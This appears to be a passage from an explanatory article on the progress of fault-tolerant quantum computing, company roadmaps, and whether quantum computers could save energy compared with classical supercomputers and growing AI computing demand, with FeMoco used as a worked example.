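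In December, Quantinuum announced a small computation that it described as universal and fault-tolerant, with GPUs correcting errors as it ran. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* reports that the final decoding for the hardest test, a Toffoli gate, still happened after the run.

IBM has demonstrated larger calculations by detecting errors and throwing away the faulty runs. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Gambetta and Javadi-Abhari, 2026) describes a 64-qubit calculation, encoded in 76 physical qubits, that is hard for ordinary computers to reproduce. Its fidelity, a measure of how close the result is to the ideal one, was at least 0.349 out of 1. The method becomes impractical for long calculations because almost every run would contain an error.

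Machines that use uncharged atoms, held in place by lasers, can have many more qubits. Atom Computing built an array of 1,180 in 2023. In September 2026, Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. However, Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that the company's code can only detect errors, not correct them. These logical qubits are therefore much less useful than 30 with full error correction.

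#### Roadmaps

Google showed in 2024 that larger error-correcting codes reduced errors on its Willow chip. In October 2026 it demonstrated a way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates need with fewer resources. The method cut errors in those states about 40-fold but kept only 8% of attempts. Google's roadmap leads to a machine with a million physical qubits, but Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists no target date for it.

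IBM said in 2025 that by 2029 it would build a machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations, followed by one with 2,000 logical qubits from 2033. The best current methods for simulating FeMoco need about 1,460 logical qubits, so only the later machine would be large enough. Proctor and colleagues calculate that progress would have to be four times as fast as in the past to reach useful scientific calculations in the early 2030s, the target in some roadmaps.

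*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) projects that the first practical uses will need between a million and a billion operations on logical qubits, and that broad use in chemistry and materials science will need up to a trillion. Even if every company met its targets, the world would have a few such machines in the early 2030s. By then, AI's computing would have grown more than a millionfold if it had doubled every four months.

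### Could quantum computers save energy?

Quantum operations are reversible, so the Landauer limit does not apply to them directly. But error correction constantly measures and resets qubits, and the surrounding equipment uses far more energy than the qubits do. Google estimated that the 53-qubit machine it used in a 2019 experiment drew up to 26 kilowatts. Most of that went to the refrigerator that kept the chip close to absolute zero, and about 3 kilowatts went to electronics.

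Suppose the future machine that Hoefler and colleagues imagined drew only 26 kilowatts, although a larger machine would almost certainly need more. At 10,500 multiplications a second, each would use about 2.5 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, less than a trillionth as much. Ion and atom machines don't need such cold refrigerators, but they run much more slowly, so they may not use less energy per operation.

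Babbush and colleagues expected their conclusions about time to hold for energy too. Their formula can test this if we multiply each machine's time per step by its power and drop S, because using more classical processors shortens a calculation but hardly changes its energy use. If the quantum computer draws 26 kilowatts and one classical processor core draws 10 watts, annealing with a quadratic speedup would save energy only on problems that take the quantum computer more than 2,000 years. With a quartic speedup, that threshold would fall to about 40 minutes.

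The savings could be large for problems with big speedups, and FeMoco is the standard example. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* how long computing its ground-state energy would take on a future machine from their company, Alice & Bob. The machine's "cat qubits" suppress one of the two main types of error, so they need less error correction. A simpler model of FeMoco, with 54 electron orbitals, would take about a day on 6,808 cat qubits, and a more detailed one, with 76 orbitals, would take 3.3 days on 7,462.

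These estimates assume that the suppressed type of error almost never happens. With a less demanding assumption, the simpler model needs about 12,000 qubits. Kroell and colleagues also report that ordinary computers have now solved both models, so they no longer treat FeMoco as an example of a quantum advantage but as a way to compare quantum designs.

For the 76-orbital model, other researchers combined several approximate calculations and extrapolated the answer from them. At ideal efficiency, this would take less than a minute on Frontier, a US supercomputer that draws roughly 20 megawatts. The extrapolation has no guaranteed margin of error. A classical method that reached the same accuracy without extrapolating would take an estimated 22.9 hours.

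| Method for the 76-orbital model | Time | Approximate energy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, with extrapolation | under 1 minute | 0.3 MWh |
| Frontier, without extrapolation | 22.9 hours | 460 MWh |
| Cat-qubit computer drawing 26 kW | 3.3 days | 2 MWh |
| Cat-qubit computer drawing 500 kW | 3.3 days | 40 MWh |

The 500-kilowatt figure assumes that the power for control electronics grows in proportion to the number of qubits, starting from Google's 3 kilowatts for 53 qubits. On these estimates, the quantum computer would use between a tenth and a two-hundredth of the energy of the more rigorous classical method, but at least six times as much as the quick classical method. A real calculation might also need several runs.

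The quantum computer's advantage should grow with the size of the molecule, because the computation needed for exact classical methods rises much faster than for quantum ones. Quantum computers could therefore save a lot of energy on the hardest problems in chemistry and materials science, and might one day help to find better materials for chips, batteries or power lines.

Those calculations use little electricity compared with what AI would need. If quantum computers replaced fifty supercomputers the size of Frontier and used no power themselves, they would free one gigawatt, about 3% of the 30 gigawatts that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw. With computing demand doubling every four months, AI would have used up that extra gigawatt in about a week at the start of 2026, even with more efficient chips.

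If quantum computers could take over a share s of AI's own work without using any energy, they would delay its growth by

delay = 4 months × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s))

If demand doubles every four months, moving a tenth of the work to quantum computers would delay the point at which conventional computers reach any given workload by 18 days, and moving half would delay it by four months. Quantum computers couldn't take over close to half with any known algorithm, because language models spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication. They might replace some of the AI computing that goes into predicting the properties of molecules and materials. They might equally increase demand for AI computing, if chemists used their results to train better AI models.
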